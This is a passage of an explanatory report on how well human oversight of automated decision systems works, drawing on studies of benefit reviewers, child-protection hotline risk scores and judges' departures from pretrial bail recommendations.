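# What human oversight of automated systems delivers in practice

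## The roles people are given in automated processes, and how to tell whether they help

Human oversight means that a person reviews an automated system's output or monitors its operation, and has the power to change or stop it. Organisations use it where software scores, ranks, flags or decides things that matter to people, such as which families a child protection office investigates, who gets a job interview, or how much benefit a household receives. The software need not be artificial intelligence (AI), since a program that applies simple eligibility rules raises many of the same questions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both AI and rule-based systems.

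The usual argument for oversight is that people can catch software's mistakes, and sometimes they can. But the EDPS warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

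### One benefit claim, four roles

In a housing benefit office that has automated most of its work, a woman who has lost her job might apply online. The software cannot read her photographed payslip and has no rule for deciding whether the man at her address is her partner or a lodger. A clerk types in the wages and records a judgment about the man. Few people would call this oversight, since the clerk has not yet seen any output, but the system cannot proceed without the clerk's input, and a mistake at this stage affects every later step.

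The system then calculates that she earns too much and recommends refusal. Her file goes to a reviewer, the person who sees a system's output on a particular case and can accept or change it. No letter goes out until the reviewer presses a button. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as paying her anyway, is called an override.

If she had been renewing an old claim, no reviewer would have opened the file. The system processes several thousand renewals a night by itself, while a supervisor watches the totals and can halt the run if refusals suddenly double.

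A claimant who is refused can appeal, which means asking a person to reconsider the decision. The appeals officer may read claims more carefully than anyone else in the process, but sees only those where the claimant noticed a mistake and had the patience to object. Claimants who received too much rarely appeal, so the officer seldom sees overpayments.

People who study these arrangements describe them in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if the system produces no decision unless that person acts, as with the clerk and the reviewer. A person is *on the loop* if the system decides by default and the person can step in, as the supervisor can. *Over the loop* has no settled meaning of its own. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, issued by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, treats it as another name for on the loop. The European Commission's *Ethics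 guidelines for trustworthy AI* use "human-in-command" as their third term instead.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, clarify the vocabulary by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process stops and a switch if it carries on. They also count as "on the loop" some people who are not watching live, such as someone who reads the logs each week and adjusts the system, or someone who sets its limits beforehand and revises them with experience. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person can still set its sensitivity. In the benefit office, the equivalent might be a ceiling on what the system may deduct from a payment. The appeals officer fits the scheme awkwardly because they can change an individual decision only after it is made, and only if the claimant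 asks.

The volume of decisions often limits which roles people can take. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, according to the PDPC. It does not involve people in individual allocations, partly because they could not keep up and partly because a poor match does little harm.

Giving people a place in the process also does not guarantee them the power to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under such conditions, a gate easily becomes nominal review, in which a person formally approves a case without examining it.

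### What people expect of oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical, ethical and legal reasons for having a person oversee an automated system. The legal reason is that some laws now require it. These reasons rest on three expectations. Oversight should reduce errors. It should provide individual treatment, with someone weighing circumstances the form doesn't cover. It should also make someone answerable, so that the claimant can ask that person for reasons and a superior or a court can hold the person to them.

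An office can meet one of these and miss the others. A reviewer might listen to the woman, explain the decision and sign it, yet over a year's claims make the payments less accurate than the software would have. People will disagree about whether the listening is worth the lost accuracy, but they need to know about the loss first. Answerability can also be hollow. Gaube and colleagues describe badly designed oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

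### Why checking a machine is hard

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated routine control and kept an operator for emergencies. She observed that a designer who sees the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

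Operators get worse at manual control when they rarely practise it. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent months watching screens may overshoot and make it oscillate. Knowledge fades too, because recall depends on how often a person uses what they know. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. This loss of skill and knowledge is now called deskilling.

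Watching an automatic system is no easier. Even highly motivated people, she reported, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company asks operators to judge whether the system is doing the job well, after installing it because it does the job better than they do. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

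Not all of this applies to office work. A benefits reviewer normally has minutes or hours, where a pilot may have seconds, and can look things up. But the argument about practice does apply well. If software settles all the simple claims, a new member of staff sees only the complicated ones and never learns what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

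Time pressure can make office work more like control-room work. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exam exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Reviewers fail in different directions, and researchers distinguish three tendencies. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

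- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Example: the reviewer approves the woman's refusal although the payslip in her file shows that the system counted one month's wages twice.
- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even where following it would give better results. Example: after seeing one such blunder, the reviewer works out every claim by hand and makes more mistakes than the system did.
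- Selective adherence is following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Example: the reviewer accepts fraud warnings about claimants from a group he distrusts and looks for innocent explanations for everyone else.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the second tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. They then chose whether a human's forecasts, usually their own, or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. In every study, people's forecasts had more error than the model's, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the airline rankings. Seeing the model perform nevertheless made participants less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the human and the model perform, 610 saw the model do better, yet the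 group as a whole was among the least willing to choose it. Seeing the human's errors, which were often larger, did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

These participants chose one forecaster or the other outright rather than reviewing outputs case by case, so the result is better evidence about willingness to use a model than about what a reviewer does with one. Aversion is not universal either. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgment. Its survey of earlier work suggests that the preference depends on the subject, since people preferred friends to recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes. Nobody can tell from the psychology alone which way the staff of a given office will lean, so someone has to measure it.

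### When review reduces errors

The count depends on three rates. The system's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes. We assume for now that each case has only two possible outcomes, such as pay or refuse, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right one.

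Wrong outputs that slip past the reviewer make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. Right outputs that the reviewer spoils make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review it would have been *e*. Subtracting one from the other shows that review lowers the error rate only if

*c* · *e* > *f*(1 − *e*)

In words, the reviewer must correct more decisions than he or she spoils. Here is the arithmetic for 1,000 decisions and a reviewer who catches 40% of the system's errors:

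| System error rate | False override rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 85 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 40 | 9 | 69 | 49 |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 57 |

If the reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of the software's correct decisions, the results are slightly worse than with the software alone. Cutting that rate to 1% removes almost a third of the errors. At the original 5% rate, the same reviewer would triple the errors of a much better system that is wrong only 2% of the time.

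As the last row shows, a more accurate system is harder to improve by review because there are fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to spoil. At a 10% error rate, the system produces nine right outputs for each wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than nine times the false override rate. At a 2% error rate, it must be more than 49 times as high. A reviewer who caught all 20 errors but had a false override rate of 5% would still spoil 49 good decisions. Bainbridge's point about attention suggests that results may be worse in practice, since people who seldom see errors probably catch a smaller share of them.

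Review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking one line of a financial statement takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so a full check saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The experiment that used these figures had an AI model as the reviewer, so its results aren't direct evidence about people, but the time calculation applies to anyone who checks a draft.

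The table also shows that organisations cannot tell whether review works from the override rate, the figure they can most easily produce. In the second row the reviewer overrides 49 decisions and errors fall from 100 to 69. In the third the reviewer overrides a similar number, 57, but errors rise from 20 to 61. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, and counting overrides does not show how many are right. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything unread.

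To measure *c* and *f*, someone must know the right answer independently, whether from later events, from a second and more thorough examination, or from having planted the errors. *EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If each case had had only two possible outcomes and every disagreement had been an override, review at those rates would have reduced the total number of errors only for a system that was wrong more than about 18% of the time. The experts caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of those that were two points off on the rating scale and 55% of those that were four points off.

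The formula gives all errors equal weight, but wrongly refusing a family help with rent is worse than slightly overpaying them. An office may reasonably accept 45 small overpayments to prevent 40 evictions. The formula also treats every error a reviewer spots as fixed. When a decision has many possible answers, such as a sum of money, a reviewer can rightly reject the system's figure and replace it with another wrong one.

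*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) separates the two steps, again with AI models in both roles. One model answers, another reviews, and the first revises. When a model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer but did not significantly improve accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair. A reviewer from a different family of models detected fewer errors, but 43% of its rejections led to a repair, and accuracy rose. The self-reviewer's 18 false rejections did little damage, mainly because the answering model kept its correct answer after 15 of them. If it had changed its answer all 18 times, accuracy would have dropped below the level without any review.

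*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the same division of labour with human staff in the main US food-benefit programme. Software flags suspect payments and staff try to correct them. In the base case, the software flags 80% of detectable errors and staff fix 80% of those, so together they correct 64% of detectable errors. When staff review only flagged cases, raising either the software's detection rate or the staff's success rate from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the study's target from 17 to 21.

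## Child protection hotlines: social workers with a risk score

In the United States, child protection agencies handle about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, as Grimon and Mills report in *Better Together?* (2026). Agencies cannot visit every family, so their staff decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate. An investigator goes to the home if staff "screen in" a report, but if they "screen out" the report, the family often never learns that anyone made it. An investigation can traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong, and a missed report can leave a child with someone who is hurting them. Appeals offer little protection against missed reports, since a neglected child is in no position to contest a decision not to investigate.

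Some child protection agencies give hotline social workers a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a future event is for a person or case. Researchers have studied the results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and in two Colorado counties.

### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as state law defines it. Allegheny County's staff decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). One screener reads the report, looks up the family in the county's records and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews.

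In the Colorado counties, teams make the decisions. The county that Grimon and Mills studied has three or four teams of about five people that meet every weekday morning. Typically one member looks up the family's history while another types notes that everyone can see. The team discusses the case until its members agree.

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues built the scoring tools for all three counties. The scores run from 1 to 20 and estimate the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. In Grimon and Mills's county, that chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The developers chose removal because it is one of the stronger signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. But officials and courts decide whether to remove a child, so removal is an indirect measure of abuse.

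Staff have one large advantage over the Colorado models, which do not consider the report that has just come in. The models use history, such as earlier reports about anyone in the household. A child with no history may get a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse, which the law requires staff to investigate. A family with a long record may get a high score even if the new complaint describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

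*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that staff weigh and the model leaves out, including whether the caller is a nurse or a parent going through a divorce, whether a counsellor already sees the family, and which parent's home the child sleeps in. Staff also treat a parent's drinking differently if the parent drives the child while drunk.

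This makes the job different from that of the benefits reviewer in the previous section, who checks whether the software applied the rules correctly. A social worker can think a score of 19 is accurate and still have a good reason to screen the report out, for example because an investigator visited last month.

### The Allegheny glitch

Allegheny introduced its tool in August 2016. The first version combined two predictions, one of removal and one of a further report about the same child, and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, but staff could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

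For a time, the database sometimes returned zeros instead of real information about a family, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to the end of 2017.

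The glitch gave researchers a rare direct test of whether staff catch errors, because nobody could ethically plant false scores in a child abuse hotline. It put false scores into real cases, handled by experienced staff who did not know that anyone would later check their responses.

Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that band. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it.

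Staff overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. If the recalculated label were always the right decision, review would reduce errors only if at least 40% of the displayed labels were wrong, which seems unlikely because most scores were close to correct. But a correctly calculated label can still be the wrong decision for a particular child. The study is good evidence that staff could to some degree distinguish faulty scores from sound ones, but it doesn't show how often they were right about the child.

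We also don't know whether staff noticed anything odd about the scores. They could still open the underlying records, which contained the history missing from the calculation. Someone who judged the case from its file would have corrected for a wrong score without suspecting it was wrong. Staff had not ignored the tool, though. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

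All this depended on people who could interpret raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned the job before the score existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of plant operators. De-Arteaga and colleagues are also unsure whether showing staff the tool's inputs would have helped. Staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

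### A randomized trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills measured what happened to the children, whereas the glitch study compares decisions with scores. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned households so that teams could see the scores for one group but not for the other. A family that came back to the agency's attention stayed in its original group. Teams could choose whether to consult the score, and they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

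The researchers used statewide hospital records. This avoids a problem with the agency's own data, which depend partly on which families it chooses to visit. They counted six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

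| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Self-harm or assault | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

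All six outcomes fell, but none of the individual results meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, including the 21% drop in injury admissions that the authors emphasise. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly meets the threshold (p = 0.046). The authors had specified the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values of up to 0.10. The tool also reduced the share of children with extreme harm, defined as the worst 1% of the whole sample, from 1.5% to about 0.6%. That result is statistically stronger, but the authors had not planned the test.

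Two checks make the findings more believable. The tool had no detectable effect on lower-priority hospital visits, which have less to do with maltreatment. It also made no difference when the team tried to look up a family's score but the system was down.

The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate. They screened in about 30% of children with or without the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. With the tool, investigators found an existing injury on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The children whom teams screened out also went on to suffer somewhat less harm, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

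The clearest example is children with the highest score, 20, whom the team decided not to investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. Teams using the tool still screened out many children with that score, but they seem to have chosen better which ones.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. The teams' notes fit this explanation. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of cases, compared with 59% without it, and used words about timing, such as "prior" or "new", in 69%, compared with 65%. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted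 the same conversation.

### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the software decided by itself, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead. They took the children whose scores the teams had not seen, ranked them by score and imagined a rule that investigates the top 30%. Each child then falls into one of four groups:

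- The team and the rule both choose to investigate. The child's actual outcome stands.
- The team and the rule both choose not to. The actual outcome stands here too.
- The team investigated but the rule would not. The authors assume that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the rule.
- The team did not investigate but the rule would. The authors subtract a benefit from the child's recorded harm and repeat the calculation for a range of possible benefits.

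Teams with the score did better than this rule unless an investigation reduces harm by more than about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care differed from other children by about half a standard deviation. The paper concludes that people using the score do better than either people or software alone.

In that claim, the comparison with people alone comes from a randomized trial, while the comparison with software alone comes from a model and shows a difference small enough to be chance. The paper argues that the software-only rule would probably do worse in practice because the model made a generous assumption about it. That is reasonable, but the rule is also weak competition because it ignores what the caller said. The result shows that staff should not hand the decision to this score, but software that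 could read the report might do better.

The paper also considers whether the county should require an investigation above some high score. It finds little benefit, because teams with the tool were already identifying most of the high-scoring children who went on to suffer harm.

### Douglas County: two changed decisions

The score looks much less useful in recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county tested its own version of the tool in a separate randomized trial and let researchers film some of the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. Teams had access to the score for only some of the reports.

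The county told teams to discuss each report and reach an initial view before looking at the score. When the score matched their view, they said so and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless. Faced with a 12, one said, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

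When the score differed from their own judgment, teams usually discounted it, saying that it put too much weight on old events or a parent's drinking, or that it left out services the family was already receiving. The researchers found just two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team looked again at unexplained cuts on a child because the score was 16. In the other, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but acted on it after seeing a score of 20. Across the reports, the researchers found no statistical link between the score and the decision.

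This looks like selective adherence, although many of the teams' objections were sound. The model did leave out the current report, and the family might already have a counsellor. Other objections rested on guesswork. Some staff admitted they had not read the training material, and teams often assumed the score included parents' criminal records, which it did not. The transcripts do show that teams examined unwelcome scores more closely than welcome ones. A team that does this will miss cases where it and the score are wrong in the same direction.

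### How both findings can be true

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both counties, a higher score did not make an investigation more likely. Grimon and Mills found that the benefit came from which children teams chose to investigate at a given score. The Douglas researchers looked for decisions that changed after the team saw the score. If a score leads someone to ask about a younger sibling, and the team then makes a better first decision, their method would miss the improvement because no decision was reversed.

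When teams look at the score may also matter. In Grimon and Mills's county, teams usually looked at it after hearing the full report but before they finished deliberating. In Douglas County, they looked at it after forming a view, when it was easier to treat the score as a challenge to that view. No study has compared the two sequences directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

A few changed decisions can also make a measurable difference. The trial's strongest result, the fall in extreme harm, involved fewer than one child in a hundred. Forty-one meetings might include only one or two such children, and Douglas County's two reversals both involved serious allegations. The transcripts also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had little experience with it.

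The trial may overstate the benefit. Its main result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it comes from one county. A second trial of similar size with hospital records would settle more than further argument about the transcripts. Douglas County's trial could not do this, because the pandemic disrupted it and its design left it too small to detect effects on children's health.

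Both counties used teams, so teamwork alone cannot explain the difference between them. Grimon and Mills suspect that it helped, and it gave staff conditions that many reviewers lack. Their teams averaged 20 minutes per report and Douglas County's averaged 12, both far longer than Faas and colleagues' graders had for each answer. Team members also had to give their reasons aloud, which gave colleagues with doubts a chance to object. In the sexual abuse case, one person saw the score and said, "I don't feel comfortable," and the decision then changed.

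But discussion can also lead a group to disregard a warning, as it often did in Douglas County's teams. There is little direct evidence on teams. Larger teams in the trial reduced some gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but they did not clearly prevent more harm, and the trial did not assign team sizes at random. Allegheny's screeners coped with many of the faulty scores without a team, although they had a supervisor. Discussion probably makes review more useful when people have time, hold different information and can still change the decision, but it hasn't been proven necessary.

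### Race, and the case against scoring

About 13% of Allegheny County's population is Black, but half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child. Critics fear that a model trained on such records will count past suspicion as evidence of future risk. Families who use public services also leave more data behind than those who can pay for private help. Oregon stopped using a screening algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped plans for one partly for the same reason. Allegheny has faced widespread criticism too.

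Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether the Allegheny tool worsened racial disparities. They examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, leaving out those that the law requires staff to investigate. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar allegations and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool cut it by about half. The racial gap in removals from home also shrank by about half, although the more demanding of the study's two tests supports this less strongly.

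Most of the reduction in the screening gap came from the highest-scoring reports, where the tool recommends an investigation by default and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. Much of the improvement therefore came from limiting screeners' discretion. The overall gap later widened again, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, have a direct interest in the outcome. They disclose that Allegheny County hired them to build the tool, that they still work with the county and that they have interests in a data analytics company. These ties are a reason to want independent replication, though they don't make the results wrong. Replication is especially important because the study compares periods before and after the county adopted the tool instead of using random assignment.

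An earlier study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), compares the decisions of staff using the Allegheny tool with those the tool would have made alone, and finds that staff reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical because the county never intended the tool to work alone. The two findings are compatible, since staff can reduce a disparity that the score would produce even though the score reduces one that staff would produce without it.

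Grimon and Mills report the same pattern in Colorado, but with much weaker evidence. They estimate that the tool cut the gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and other children by 55% to 82%. None of these changes is statistically significant, and the p-value for Black children is 0.55. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, but it came from a software error.

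The finding on investigations is stronger but fragile. Without the tool, teams were over 40 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and the result is not statistically significant in the preregistered version of the test.

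The trial also supports part of the critics' case. If the agency had used the score alone to choose whom to investigate, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did without the score, with no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm. But the score also predicted later hospital visits, which the developers had no access to when they built it. This suggests it reflects some real danger to children as well as the agency's past habits.

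Some objections concern more than accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which affected communities' views of scoring depended partly on whether they trusted the child welfare system at all. About 37% of American children go through an investigation before adulthood. In both Allegheny and the Colorado trial, the tool changed which families received a visit but left the overall rate about the same, so it offers little to someone who thinks agencies investigate too many families.

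## Bail hearings: when judges depart from the recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides how the accused person will wait for trial. The judge can release them on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money as security (bail), or keep them in jail. People who cannot raise the money stay in jail even though no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

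Judges decide bail quickly, in pretrial hearings that last two to five minutes (Esthappan 2025, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*). Many courts therefore give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Some courts also add a recommendation, such as "release" or "detain". The recommendation depends on both the predicted risk and a policy choice about how much risk to accept.

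*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It shows the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The tool recommends detention when the score for new arrests is 6, which is about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with check-ins.

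Judges could override the tool for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

Nobody can count how many of a judge's overrides were right, because no record can show whether someone the judge detained would have come back on time. The court's records show disappearances only among people the judge released.

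Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review the research on such tools in *Man and Machine*, call this the selective label problem. Researchers cannot safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Angelova and her co-authors assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful.

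Judges also differ in how lenient they are. A judge who releases 95% of defendants is taking more chances than one who releases 70%, which reflects a different view of acceptable risk and not necessarily less skill. The authors deal with both difficulties in four steps:

1. They match the tool to the judge. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores.
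2. They work out how much misconduct that rule would have produced. This requires the misconduct rate of everyone below the cut-off, including people whom judges in fact detained. Because judges worked rotating shifts, chance largely determined who got which judge, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. A judge who released nearly everyone below the cut-off therefore reveals the rate for nearly the whole group.
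3. Where no judge was that lenient, they plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. For the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the line ends at a misconduct rate of 13.8%. For all defendants it ends at 14.7%.
4. They subtract the rule's misconduct rate from the judge's. A judge who disagrees with the tool only about how many people to release scores zero. A positive result means that the judge picked riskier people than the tool would have.

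The authors then adjust the results for luck, since some judges decided only a few hundred cases or fewer.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

Overrides increased misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

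Nearly 70% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. That figure is much less certain than the 90%, because its margin of error runs from about 40% to almost all judges. But another comparison supports it. Of the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, this means that the people judges jailed would have been less likely on average to commit misconduct than those they released, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Releasing everyone would still not reduce total misconduct, because more people would be free to commit it.

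The differences between judges do not look like luck, because they partly persisted from each judge's earlier cases to later ones. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the tool's, that judge's later cases averaged 0.69 points above it.

The tool was unremarkable. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points and outperformed 95% of judges.

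These judges had little chance to learn information the tool lacked. They generally decided from a short written report before the hearing. At the hearing, the defendant appeared by video from jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. By contrast, Allegheny's hotline staff, who caught some badly wrong scores, could open a family's full records. These findings are therefore strong evidence about quick decisions based on a short report, but weaker evidence about what judges could do with more time and information.

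### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%. The authors instead divided the judges into those who were very likely worse than the tool and a "high-skill" group of the rest. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

The high-skill judges and the other judges overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores, so a court could not have identified the better judges by monitoring override rates. Both groups also treated criminal records and the other information behind the score in much the same way. The researchers checked this by building models that imitated each group's decisions using only the information the tool had. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges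 did better than the model of their decisions and the other judges did worse than theirs, because the groups differed in how they used everything else in the report.

The weaker judges were tougher on people with an out-of-state address or no phone number, although neither is a strong sign of misconduct. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult and people a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat to others, although both are warning signs.

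High-skill and low-skill judges also set different release conditions. For defendants with the same risk score, low-skill judges demanded money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. High-skill judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim. Some of their advantage may therefore come from preventing misconduct among the people they released rather than from predicting it better.

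Weaker judges also reacted more to alarming cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Across all judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable reduction in the misconduct rate.

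Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide on money bail. The high-skill group put more weight on mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances, while the less skilled group put more weight on race. With so few judges, these answers can only suggest an explanation.

A court could not have identified the better judges from their CVs. Experience, party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the study tested many characteristics, so this one significant result could be due to chance.

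Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides suits every court. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Their suggestions include telling judges what happened to the people they released, and adding to the tool the information that the best judges use.

### Were the judges trying to predict misconduct?

A judge might release a risky defendant out of mercy because she has small children at home, and the method would wrongly count that as poor prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is severe in sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and deterrence.

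The authors' main answer is that bail law in this city allows no such aims. Judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly. The authors also tested several other aims that judges might have:

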